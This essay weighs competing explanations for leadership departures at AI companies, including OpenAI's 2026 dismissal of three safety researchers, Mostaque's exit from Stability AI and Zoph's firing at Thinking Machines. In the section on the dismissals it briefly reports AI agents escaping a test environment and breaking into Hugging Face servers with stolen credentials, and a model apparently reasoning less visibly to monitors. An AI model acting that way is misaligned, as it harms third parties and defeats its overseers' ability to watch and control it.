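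A friendly farewell is also weaker evidence of what its writer thought, since people who were glad to have worked at the company and people who could not afford to criticize it will both write one. Because employees had to keep the agreements secret, readers before May 2024 could not know how far to discount what they read.

Critics who still want to be heard have a strong reason to speak anonymously. But anonymous evidence falls into the least reliable category, and the company can dismiss it as gossip. Much of the early reporting on Altman's dismissal and on the computing pledge came from unnamed people. Some of them may have had first-hand knowledge that they would have shared under their own names if OpenAI had not threatened their equity.

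The agreements did not stop people from testifying when a court required it, which is one reason the testimony in Musk's lawsuit added so much. But witnesses testify only about the issues in a case, and Musk's lawyers had little reason to ask about most departures.

Releasing people from these agreements did not make everyone willing to talk. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies not to punish staff for raising concerns about risk. Six of the eleven from OpenAI stayed anonymous, including four who still worked there and could lose their jobs as well as their equity.

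### Three dismissals in the autumn of 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company accused them of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). OpenAI did not name them or describe the information. A week later, the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight and advisory groups.

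The dispute arose from two events that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a team of three who worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. One was Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research who was working as a METR contractor. Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

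The second event came on September 1, when The Information published an article about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and safety researchers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that outside researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. This was a sensitive subject for the three, who had worked on keeping such reasoning readable and had helped write a 2025 paper on how easily that readability could be lost.

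### What each side says

OpenAI gave its fullest public answer on October 9, the day after the letter. It wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It also wrote that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, involving a number of violations.

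In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny that they dealt with outsiders in any way their jobs did not allow. Each reports a different problem:

- Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him, in person and not in writing, that the company was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies while the investigation went on.
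- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree on keeping their models' reasoning readable. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he consulted his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

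They also deny leaking the Astra story, which they argue damaged their own negotiations with other companies. They mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which OpenAI never raised with them. Balesni goes further than the joint letter and believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

These accounts are at least partly compatible. OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak for how he shared information with METR without objecting to his raising safety concerns. He could also have broken a rule in good faith if the rule was new or unclear. OpenAI has not publicly tied the dismissals to METR, but that omission is not a denial of what Korbak says he was told.

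### The Signal messages

More detail came out on October 22 in a second Wall Street Journal article, which two other outlets summarize. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI had not approved Signal for such use, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

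Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the investigation began after the Astra article, and that OpenAI suspected the three of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs. Both summaries are based on the same report.

Disappearing messages look bad, but people also use them for ordinary security, and they destroy evidence that could have cleared the researchers or proved the case against them. Greenblatt's role also makes the chats harder to interpret, because OpenAI had let him onto its premises to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Some of what he discussed with Korbak and Balesni may have been information that OpenAI wanted him to have, though that would not include details of an unrelated model design.

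If the investigation began as a search for the source of the Astra story, that would explain why OpenAI dismissed three people at once for what they describe as different offences. Investigators looking for a leak would have examined everyone with the relevant access and found any other breaches. This is a guess, but it fits both sides' accounts. The claim that the search for a leak explains the timing is *partly supported*, because it rests on a single newspaper report. OpenAI also had reason to worry about secrecy because police had arrested one of its engineers weeks earlier for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

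### An earlier case and a confounding factor

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers for alleged leaks before. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner, who had earlier signed the Future Fund's resignation letter, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI had told him that it was dismissing him instead of warning him because he had sent the board a memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure.

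Wang sees such cases as a pattern, and told remaining employees that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. The pattern is real, but one would expect it whether the company was punishing critics or enforcing its confidentiality rules fairly. People who talk a lot with outside safety organizations are more likely to criticize their employer, and they also have more chances to break those rules.

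According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and Wang had coined the term "pacing" that the petition used. This counts against the idea that OpenAI dismissed people for their opinions alone, because if supporting the petition were enough, it would have had to dismiss hundreds of people. Perhaps OpenAI objected only to those who organized such efforts or discussed them with outsiders, but that is a narrower accusation and needs its own evidence.

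### What happened to the outside audits

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it has not done so. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements under which staff from METR and three other organizations will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. It also published protocols for matters such as discussions with employees and the timing of publications. These partly meet the researchers' request for clear rules, but they were written in November, so they are not evidence of what the rules were in August.

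Their related fear, that auditors would get narrower access, is harder to dismiss. On September 12, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the new programme fell far short of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Nobody has shown that the dismissals were connected to the narrower terms.

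### What would decide between the accounts

OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed broke its rules, and they say it punished them for their safety work. Both claims are *unresolved*, as is the researchers' warning that the dismissals have made other employees afraid to speak. The main evidence for that warning so far is the researchers' own word. Most of the missing evidence is probably in OpenAI's files, but the company has not published its investigation, and employers often have legal reasons to keep such findings private.

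| Disputed point | Evidence that would favour OpenAI | Evidence that would favour the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | A written rule from before the messages that he clearly broke | Instructions that let him share the information in question |
| Balesni's work with other companies | Documents he sent out with confidential details still in them | Emails in which managers approved what he shared |
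| Wang's access to an executive's email | Logs showing that she opened several messages or reported none | Her request to remove the access, and a prompt report to the executive |
| The Signal chats | Surviving messages to Greenblatt about model designs | Messages that deal only with work OpenAI had authorized |
| The Astra leak | Proof that one of the three was the source | Proof that someone else was |
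| OpenAI's motive | Dismissals of other staff for similar breaches | Milder treatment of other staff for similar breaches |

The evidence on motive matters most, because the researchers could have broken a rule and still be right about why OpenAI dismissed them. If many employees used Signal for work and only these three lost their jobs over how they handled information, the violations would look like a pretext. A claim of retaliation would be much less plausible if OpenAI had also dismissed engineers with no interest in safety policy for the same conduct.

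## Founder departures at Stability AI in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2026

OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 give different reasons for the dismissals. Similar disputes occur at AI companies not controlled by a charity. Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI in March 2024. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, dismissed a co-founder of her new company, Thinking Machines Lab, in January 2026. Mostaque and Murati reportedly each had enough votes to control their company's board, so neither departure followed a lost vote.

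### Mostaque's resignation

Stability AI, a London company, became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an open-source program that turns written descriptions into images. The following month, the American investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led a $101 million funding round that valued the company at $1 billion. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) gives the fullest account of what followed, based on 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents.

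Late on March 22, 2024, Stability announced that Mostaque had left his post as CEO and the board "to pursue decentralized AI", VentureBeat reported. He told Fortune that he envisioned separate models for countries, sciences and industries, connected by shared infrastructure. He also said that his shares had given him too much power over Stability and called for "more transparent and distributed governance in AI", according to The Decoder's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque steps down to focus on decentralized AI*.

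This explanation fits his 2022 pitch to investors, which presented Stability as an open alternative to OpenAI. But he also told Fortune that he had majority control of the company's shares, and a majority shareholder can normally choose the directors even without running the company. Resigning would therefore have done little to reduce his excessive power unless he also gave up shares or votes. A belief in decentralized AI also doesn't explain why he left that March.

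### Stability's money, staff and investors

Stability had been short of money for much of its life. It was behind on payments to Amazon for computing until it raised $101 million in 2022, and by mid-2023 its cash was dwindling again as computing costs rose. Sumability's *Stability AI CEO Steps Down to Pursue Decentralized AI* (2024) puts its spending at $8 million a month. At that rate, the $101 million would have lasted less than 13 months without other income, and Mostaque resigned 18 months after the deal closed.

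Mostaque had tried to raise more money, reportedly at a valuation of about $4 billion, but investors declined. He disputes that there were formal discussions about a valuation. The chipmaker Intel and the server manufacturer Supermicro did invest around the end of 2023.

Former employees told Fortune that Stability had no clear business strategy and gave its models away while it looked for revenue elsewhere. Mostaque replied that it would have been "weird" for such a company to have a defined strategy so early, and blamed a culture clash and some poor choices of leaders. He had once called a focus on revenue "strange" at a time of such breakthroughs. Shortly before he left, he said Stability aimed to take in more cash than it spent in 2024.

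Stability had also lost more than half a dozen key people in recent quarters, according to a TechCrunch report reposted by Stringer (2024) in *Stability AI CEO resigns*. Top researchers resigned in the same week as Mostaque. But people left for different reasons. Ed Newton-Rex, who led work on Stability's audio model, left because he objected to the company's approach to copyright.

The investors had turned against Mostaque much earlier. By the end of January 2023, Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on Stability's board, had told the company that it should hire a new chief executive, according to a person familiar with the matter. Lightspeed later told Stability's leaders that it was surprised by the company's cash position and that some recent figures did not match earlier discussions, according to documents that Fortune reviewed. By late October, neither firm had a representative in the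 boardroom.

On October 24 Coatue wrote to Stability's leaders, demanding that Mostaque step down and the company negotiate a sale. It also asked what Stability had paid Mostaque, his wife (who had been an executive there), and two other executives. Mostaque answered that the board had always approved such payments. But by then, three of the four remaining directors were people whose pay Coatue was asking about. The board's approval is more reassuring for the period when Viswanath was still a director.

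Coatue could not enforce its demands. Mostaque said that he held a majority of the voting power and that no mechanism existed for removing him. Another investor, Joseph Jacks, called him "a visionary and the boss" and accused Coatue and Lightspeed of trying to kick him out of his own company.

The claim that the investors removed Mostaque is *contradicted*, because they lacked the votes and he stayed for five months after Coatue's letter. The weaker claim, that their pressure contributed to his resignation, is *partly supported*. *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) connects his exit with the investors' revolt and the loss of staff. Fortune found that the leaked letter made it harder for the company to make progress, but no published document shows that this persuaded him to go.

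The explanation that Mostaque left because Stability was short of money and staff is also *partly supported*. He has conceded this only in general terms, telling Fortune that there were "better CEOs than me to scale a business". Because that remark is unflattering to him, it is more believable than his statement about decentralization. His stated wish to pursue decentralized AI is *partly supported*, since it was a longstanding interest and he had a new project in mind, but it explains what he planned to do next better than why he left. The timing is *unresolved*. He said he had been thinking about leaving for about a month, and nobody has shown whether the researchers' resignations that week determined when he left.

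### Murati's control of Thinking Machines

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 with about 30 researchers and engineers, many of them from competitors. By July it had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion.

Before the deal closed, The Information reported that documents for potential investors gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. With four other directors holding one vote each, she would have five votes of nine, and she would keep a majority however many directors joined. This gives her the final word on selling the company, paying its executives and firing them, according to a later article in The Information. The final terms may differ from those in the documents.

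The founding team would also hold shares with 100 times the usual voting weight, according to *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals* (Garfinkle, 2025). If all other shares carried the usual weight, founders who owned only 1 percent of the company would have just over half of the shareholders' votes.

Investors disagreed about whether this was wise. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that it solved a real problem, because investors gain board seats with each round of funding and can end up controlling the company. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that it "invalidates the core function of the board", which is to act as a check on major decisions. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures thought backers might accept the terms because, if the startup failed, a larger company would probably pay enough for Murati's team that the backers would get their money back.

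Thinking Machines appears to be a public benefit corporation, judging by Cliffipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a copy of the company's Wikipedia article. But if Murati can outvote the other directors, she decides in practice how to balance the public benefit against the shareholders' interests.

### Two accounts of Zoph's dismissal

On January 14, 2026, Murati wrote on X that Thinking Machines had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, its co-founder and chief technology officer, and named Soumith Chintala as his successor. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* reproduces her post, in which she praised Chintala and gave no reason for Zoph's departure.

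About an hour later Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that the company had rehired Zoph and two of his colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) quotes her as saying the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks".

Murati was more specific inside the company, but what she told staff is known only from unnamed sources. One told The Information that she announced at an all-staff meeting that she had fired Zoph for poor performance and for speaking with competitors. Metz and Schoenholz resigned on Slack during the meeting. Other reports quote her as citing "unethical conduct". Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, which summarizes a WIRED article, adds that the company had raised internal concerns that Zoph might have shared confidential information with competitors.

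Simo gave OpenAI's staff a different version in a memo the same day. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday, January 12, that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. She responded to reports that he was fired for unethical conduct by writing, "We do not share these concerns," according to Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*.

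Zoph told The Wall Street Journal that Thinking Machines fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company". He said the company had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him, and that any suggestion otherwise was "false and defamatory". The Independent relays his statement and the Journal's account of a tense meeting two days before the dismissal. At the meeting, Zoph and two others argued that he should have more power to make decisions. Murati asked in response why he had not been doing his job in recent months. Zoph had moved to a technical role with fewer responsibilities the previous summer, a change he described as common for managers.

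The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Neither disputes that Murati fired Zoph. One reason she reportedly gave her staff was that he had spoken to a competitor, and OpenAI's announcement confirms that he had, since it says he had discussed a job there for weeks. Zoph denies only that the company ever gave him the reported reasons, which could be true even if Murati gave them to her staff.

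The explanation that Zoph was in talks with a competitor is therefore *supported*, but only in the sense that he was discussing a job. Discussing a job does not mean he shared confidential information, and nobody has published evidence that he did, so that claim is *unresolved*. The claims about his performance and conduct are also *unresolved*. They come from unnamed people, and OpenAI was not a neutral judge of them, since Simo had an obvious interest in presenting Zoph as a recruit rather than someone a competitor had just fired.

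The timing is a little clearer. Murati had reportedly been unhappy with Zoph's work for months. If the reported terms are right, she could have dismissed him at any time, whereas Sutskever had waited at OpenAI for the board to change. Her unhappiness with his work therefore doesn't explain why she acted that Wednesday. Zoph's plan to leave is the most likely explanation, but it is *partly supported*. Simo probably learned about Monday's conversation from Zoph, so her memo and his statement may amount to one source. Murati may also have learned something new that week about his contacts with competitors.

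### Why the others left

The Decoder counted five employees who left Thinking Machines that week, four of them for OpenAI. They may have left because they disagreed with Murati over Zoph, but a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher called OpenAI's offers "insane" and suspected that Simo had also seen a chance to damage the startup's fundraising. Thinking Machines was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $50 billion, and several existing backers told The Information that the news had caught them completely off guard.

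Kahn and Goldman also suggest that people left because of a shortage of computing power and frustration about the company's plans. The same researcher confirmed that staff had complained about the unclear product direction but said the company had recently resolved the problem. All of this is plausible, but it rests on one unnamed person and the reporters' general knowledge of the industry. Better pay is *partly supported* as a reason for the wider departures.

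Murati played down the departures when Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked about them in June 2026. She said a new laboratory goes through a startup's usual upheavals in less time, according to The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026). By then five founding members had also gone to Meta, reportedly for packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Creative Collaboration's *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (2026) reports her view that pay is rarely the only reason people leave. Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng stepped down in July because of stress and illness and went back to OpenAI a few days later.

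Zoph left OpenAI in June after five months in charge of selling AI to businesses, and OpenAI gave no reason, according to TIC's en la Web's *Barret Zoph se va otra vez de OpenAI* (2026). In August Google confirmed that it had hired him as a vice president of research to work on its Gemini models, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026) reported. Two large companies were willing to employ him after the accusations became public, which counts slightly against the most serious reading of them. But both companies badly wanted experienced researchers and may have known only what newspapers had reported.

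### Who explains a departure when a founder is in control

In 2023 OpenAI's executives could take their complaints about Altman to a board that had the power to remove him, and Murati was one of those who did. An executive at Thinking Machines who disagreed with her would have gained little by going to the board, because her vote would have outweighed all the others. If Zoph wanted more authority and she refused, he could only accept her decision or leave.

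Founder control also affects what the public hears. After Altman's dismissal, the directors gave one explanation and he gave another, and a new board ordered an outside review. At a company like Thinking Machines, the founder can decide whether to explain a departure and whether to commission a review. Stability repeated the reason Mostaque gave for his own resignation. Competing accounts had to come from those with no say in the companies' statements, mainly Coatue in Stability's case, and Zoph and his next employer in Thinking Machines' case.

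This arrangement does make it easier to find out what happened. Murati was plainly responsible for dismissing Zoph, whereas it took sworn testimony to establish how four OpenAI directors came to vote together.

Both founders have criticized the kind of power they held, Mostaque as he resigned and Murati in *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). When Chang asked her whether people should trust Altman, Murati said that the governance of AI "should not hinge on one person" and that there should be checks and balances. The reported terms at her own company make its decisions unusually dependent on one person.

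Both founders controlled their company's votes, but this did not give them control over investors or staff. Mostaque could ignore Coatue's letter but could not make new investors buy shares. Murati could dismiss Zoph but could not stop Metz and Schoenholz from following him. OpenAI's directors had the same difficulty in 2023, although their legal power came from a charity's bylaws rather than a founder's shares.

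The early explanations also resemble those at OpenAI. The companies announced the departures in polite or neutral terms, and the accusations came afterwards, mostly from unnamed people. Several people who explained the departures worked for a competitor or had money at stake.

Much less evidence is available to test these explanations than in OpenAI's case. OpenAI's founding documents are public partly because charities must file them with the state, whereas Murati's voting rights became known through papers meant for investors. More importantly, neither case has led to a trial like Musk's, which made private documents and sworn testimony public. Fortune's reporters saw balance sheets, correspondence and some lawsuit filings about Stability, but readers have only the parts the reporters chose to describe. Zoph called the accusations against him defamatory but does not appear to have sued.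 If he sued, the most useful documents would be his messages with OpenAI before January 12 and anything Murati wrote about dismissing him before she knew that he might leave.

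## Which kinds of explanation held up

The best evidence about an AI organization's crisis has taken from an hour to eight years to come out. About an hour after Thinking Machines announced Barret Zoph's departure, OpenAI confirmed that it had been negotiating with him. Musk's 2017 quarrel with his OpenAI co-founders stayed mostly private until they met in court.

The table puts the cases side by side. Altman's dismissal and his return have separate rows because different explanations held up for each.

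| Case | First official reason | Main rival explanations | Strongest later evidence | Time until it appeared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk leaves OpenAI's board, 2018 | A potential conflict with Tesla | He failed to gain control; his co-founders betrayed the nonprofit | Emails from 2017 and 2018, Brockman's diary | 6 to 8 years | Conflict and failed bid for control *partly supported*; betrayal *contradicted* |
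| Amodei's group leaves OpenAI, 2020 | More research, less product work | Distrust of OpenAI's leaders; the Microsoft deal; ambition | Amodei's 2017 email, private notes and exit memo | 4 to 6 years | Official reason and Microsoft deal *partly supported*; distrust *supported* for Amodei; ambition *unresolved* |
| FTX collapses, 2022 | A run on a solvent exchange | Fraud; carelessness; a utilitarian gamble | Colleagues' testimony, a secret recording, FTX's code | About a year | Run *supported* for the timing, *contradicted* for the missing money; fraud *supported* |
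| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | He was "not consistently candid" | An unsafe product; commercialization; Q*; a coup by effective altruists | Sutskever's memo and the directors' sworn testimony | 2 to 2½ years | Official reason *supported*; the rivals *contradicted* as the main reason |
| Altman returns, 2023 | None | Loyalty; the share sale; Microsoft's offer; the board's mistakes | Private messages between Altman, Murati and Microsoft | About 2½ years | Microsoft's offer *supported* as the source of the staff's power; loyalty and the share sale *partly supported* |
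| Leike resigns from OpenAI, 2024 | None | Safety had lost out to products | Leike's own statement and Altman's partial concession | Days | Disagreement *supported*; a company-wide loss of priority *partly supported* |
| OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, 2026 | They mishandled sensitive information | Punishment for safety work | Reports about their Signal messages | 3 weeks | *Unresolved* |
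| Mostaque leaves Stability AI, 2024 | To pursue decentralized AI | Investors removed him; money and staff were running out | Coatue's letter and company documents seen by reporters | Partly known before he left | Official reason and shortages *partly supported*; removal by investors *contradicted* |
| Thinking Machines dismisses Zoph, 2026 | None in public | Poor work or misconduct; his plan to join a competitor | OpenAI's announcement that it had hired him | About an hour | Job talks *supported*; misconduct *unresolved* |

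### Official statements were narrow but mostly accurate

In six of the nine cases, the organization or its leader gave a reason at the start. Later evidence supported one of these reasons, Altman's lack of candour, and partly supported three more. Bankman-Fried's explanation was right about when FTX collapsed but wrong about where the money had gone. Whether OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing the three researchers was true remains unresolved.

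The reasons given in the announcements held up fairly well, but they were easy to get right because they covered so little. OpenAI cited Tesla when Musk left and omitted the fight over control. When Amodei left, it cited research and omitted his distrust. The board's statement that Altman was "not consistently candid" would have held up given almost any evidence that he had misled a board member. More specific claims in the same announcements, such as that Musk would continue donating and that the board had followed a "deliberative review process", held up less well.

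Researchers have studied official explanations mainly through the letters to shareholders in companies' annual reports. In *The justification of organizational performance*, Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer (1983) found self-serving attribution in these letters, the habit of crediting good results to one's own actions and blaming bad ones on circumstances. According to Tessarolo, Pagliarussi and da Luz (2010), in *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives*, the 1983 researchers had expected a company's performance to determine how it explained itself, but did not find that it did.

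Tessarolo and her co-authors ran a similar test on 49 Brazilian companies. They coded each company's letters for 2002, a bad year for the capital market, and 2003, a good one. Companies that had done well blamed circumstances for about the same share of their remaining bad news in both years. If the letters had simply described what happened, one would expect less blame on circumstances in the good year. The sample was small, and the results only partly supported the hypotheses.

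Executives who give a self-serving explanation may believe it. In 1991, Clapham and Schwenk studied heavily regulated companies, expecting executives to use less spin where a regulator could see through it. The executives still took credit for good results and blamed outside causes for bad ones. Clapham and Schwenk suggested that executives may remember events in a way that favours them. Other researchers think executives are deliberately managing their image, and the dispute is still open.

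This research also suggests that an admission against interest is not always strong evidence. Salancik and Meindl compared 18 years of letters from companies with stable and unstable results. Managers of the unstable companies took responsibility for bad outcomes more often, apparently because admitting a mistake made them look in control. Bankman-Fried's testimony that he had made "larger mistakes" can be read the same way, since carelessness was much less damaging to him than fraud. Mostaque's remark that there were better chief executives than him to scale a business was unflattering, but it also made his exit sound like his own sensible decision.

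Clatworthy and Jones, also in the review, found that most companies avoided explicit causal claims and did not assign specific blame for bad news. Murati's public post about Zoph fits that description. OpenAI's board in 2023 was unusual in blaming a named person, though it would not say what he had done.

### When a departure is really a dismissal

Outsiders struggle to tell even whether a chief executive left freely. Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, gathered news reports and regulatory filings on 4,141 departures from American public companies. Trained coders sorted them into eight categories. Excluding mergers, interim appointments and cases with too little information leaves 3,450 departures. The coders classed 870 of these as dismissals for job performance and 153 for personal conduct, together nearly 30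 percent. They found that only 117 executives, about 3 percent, had left for a new opportunity.

The data vendor exechange uses a different method, which gives each exit a "push-out score." Its *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* reports that about 33 percent of departures from 2017 to 2025 scored high enough to count as forced. The two totals are close, but the methods might still classify a particular person's departure differently.

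Gentry and colleagues tested that kind of agreement by comparing their data with three datasets from earlier published research. In 10 to 25 percent of cases, the datasets disagreed about whether an exit was a dismissal. One counted Ray Irani's departure as head of Occidental Petroleum as voluntary. It looked like an ordinary retirement because he was 75 and stayed on as executive chairman, but large investors had been demanding change. Companies also have a reason to hide dismissals, because an executive who leaves "voluntarily" can keep a severance package. The coders assumed that an exit was voluntary unless they found evidence against it, so 30 percent is probably too low for the share of dismissals.

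Mostaque's resignation would be hard to code under these rules because it fits both the category for people who leave for a new venture, which Gentry and colleagues say is frequent among founders, and the category for those who step down amid critical coverage of their performance. If coders with filings and press reports can disagree this often about whether a board forced someone out, any conclusion about why it did so should carry more uncertainty.

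### Trust and control, ideology and secret breakthroughs

The evidence supports explanations based on distrust or a struggle for control. Amodei distrusted OpenAI's leaders, the directors distrusted Altman, and the 2017 talks with Musk broke down over control. The evidence contradicts the stories that a secret discovery called Q* frightened the board and that effective altruists staged a coup. The claim that Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism caused the FTX fraud has somewhat more support, but nobody has shown that it is true.

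Leike is the main exception. He left over a disagreement about how much safety mattered, which is a dispute about beliefs, and the evidence supports that explanation. Amodei's objection to the "Countries" plan was also partly a matter of principle. Both men stated their objections at the time, Amodei by email to the executives concerned. The coup theory relied on who belonged to which movement, and the Q* theory on anonymous reports and guesses about what had scared Sutskever. Explanations based on beliefs can therefore hold up, but those that failed had outsiders assigning a hidden belief or event to people who had given other reasons.

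The evidence may also exaggerate the importance of trust. Musk's lawyers wanted to discredit Altman, and Bloomberg Government noted that testimony kept returning to both men's management styles and trustworthiness. Steven Molo opened his cross-examination of Altman by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to a plain yes, according to Quartz (2026). That focus was bound to produce a lot of evidence about honesty. Distrust is also easier to document than ideology, because a colleague can save a screenshot of two contradictory messages, while a director who votes partly out of concern for the distant future may never write that down.

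### Money at the start and at the end

The reversal of Altman's dismissal suggests that money better explains how a crisis ends than how it begins. The evidence contradicts the claim that the board acted mainly because of commercialization, but the pending share sale and Microsoft's ability to hire all of OpenAI's staff then made the dismissal very hard to sustain. Similarly, at Thinking Machines, Murati and Zoph fell out over his work and his plans, and higher pay probably helped draw others to OpenAI afterwards.

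Most of the other cases don't fit. Musk and his co-founders began negotiating in 2017 because computing was going to cost billions, and Musk's loss of confidence in OpenAI's funding best explains when he left. Stability was short of money long before Mostaque resigned, and the crisis at FTX was that money was missing.

The evidence supports a narrower claim. An organization's need for capital often starts the conflict, because funders want something in return. Personal payouts matter more at the end, when employees decide whom to follow. Even this claim is based on few cases, and Brockman's diary suggests it shouldn't be treated as a rule, since he was already asking himself in 2017 what would take him to $1 billion.

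### Courts and commissioned reviews

OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review of the dismissal, and the public learned more from a single day of questioning Sutskever under oath. His deposition revealed the existence of his memo, its heavy reliance on Murati, his long wait for a friendlier board, and the details of the merger talks with Anthropic. Effective Ventures also published only a summary of Mintz's findings about its leaders and FTX.

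However, WilmerHale's investigators may have known most of this in early 2024. Their client decided how much to release, whereas Musk's lawyers wanted the damaging parts made public. The public therefore learns more when evidence is compelled, but the investigators don't necessarily know more. The WilmerHale review was also much faster, finishing within four months of the dismissal, and its central finding, that trust had broken down, has held up. The Charity Commission's inquiry into Effective Ventures is a different kind of exception because an independent regulator ran it and announced the result, though it addressed a narrower question than critics had raised.

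Courts also leave questions unanswered. Because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, it never decided whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands" applied. Under that rule, someone who has behaved badly in a dispute may lose the right to a remedy in it. OpenAI based the defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its staff for a competing business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

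Most readers also get testimony secondhand, and the reports can mislead them. Khaleej Times reported that Murati, in her recorded testimony, accused Altman of "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government quoted the same words but wrote that she was describing Musk. The Khaleej Times version is much more likely, because it fits her other complaints about Altman.

### The effect of knowing the outcome

Anyone who explains a crisis afterwards knows how it ended. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on how that knowledge affects judgment, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints his paper on them.

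In the first experiment, students at two Israeli universities read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group was not told the result, and each of the other four was told that a different outcome had happened. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who were not told the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent, compared with 57.2 percent among those told that the British had won.

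The students' view of the evidence changed too. On a seven-point scale of relevance, those who thought the British had won gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who thought the Gurkas had won gave it 4.11.

Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the result. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than people who did not know it. In a third experiment, 94 students estimated how other students, who did not know the result, had answered. Those who had read an outcome estimated ratings for it 8.7 points higher than they otherwise would have. Telling people to disregard the outcome, or to answer as people who did not know it would, therefore did little to reduce its effect.

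FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records three later attempts to repeat this work, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. The other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, failed. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the danger is easy to see in these cases.

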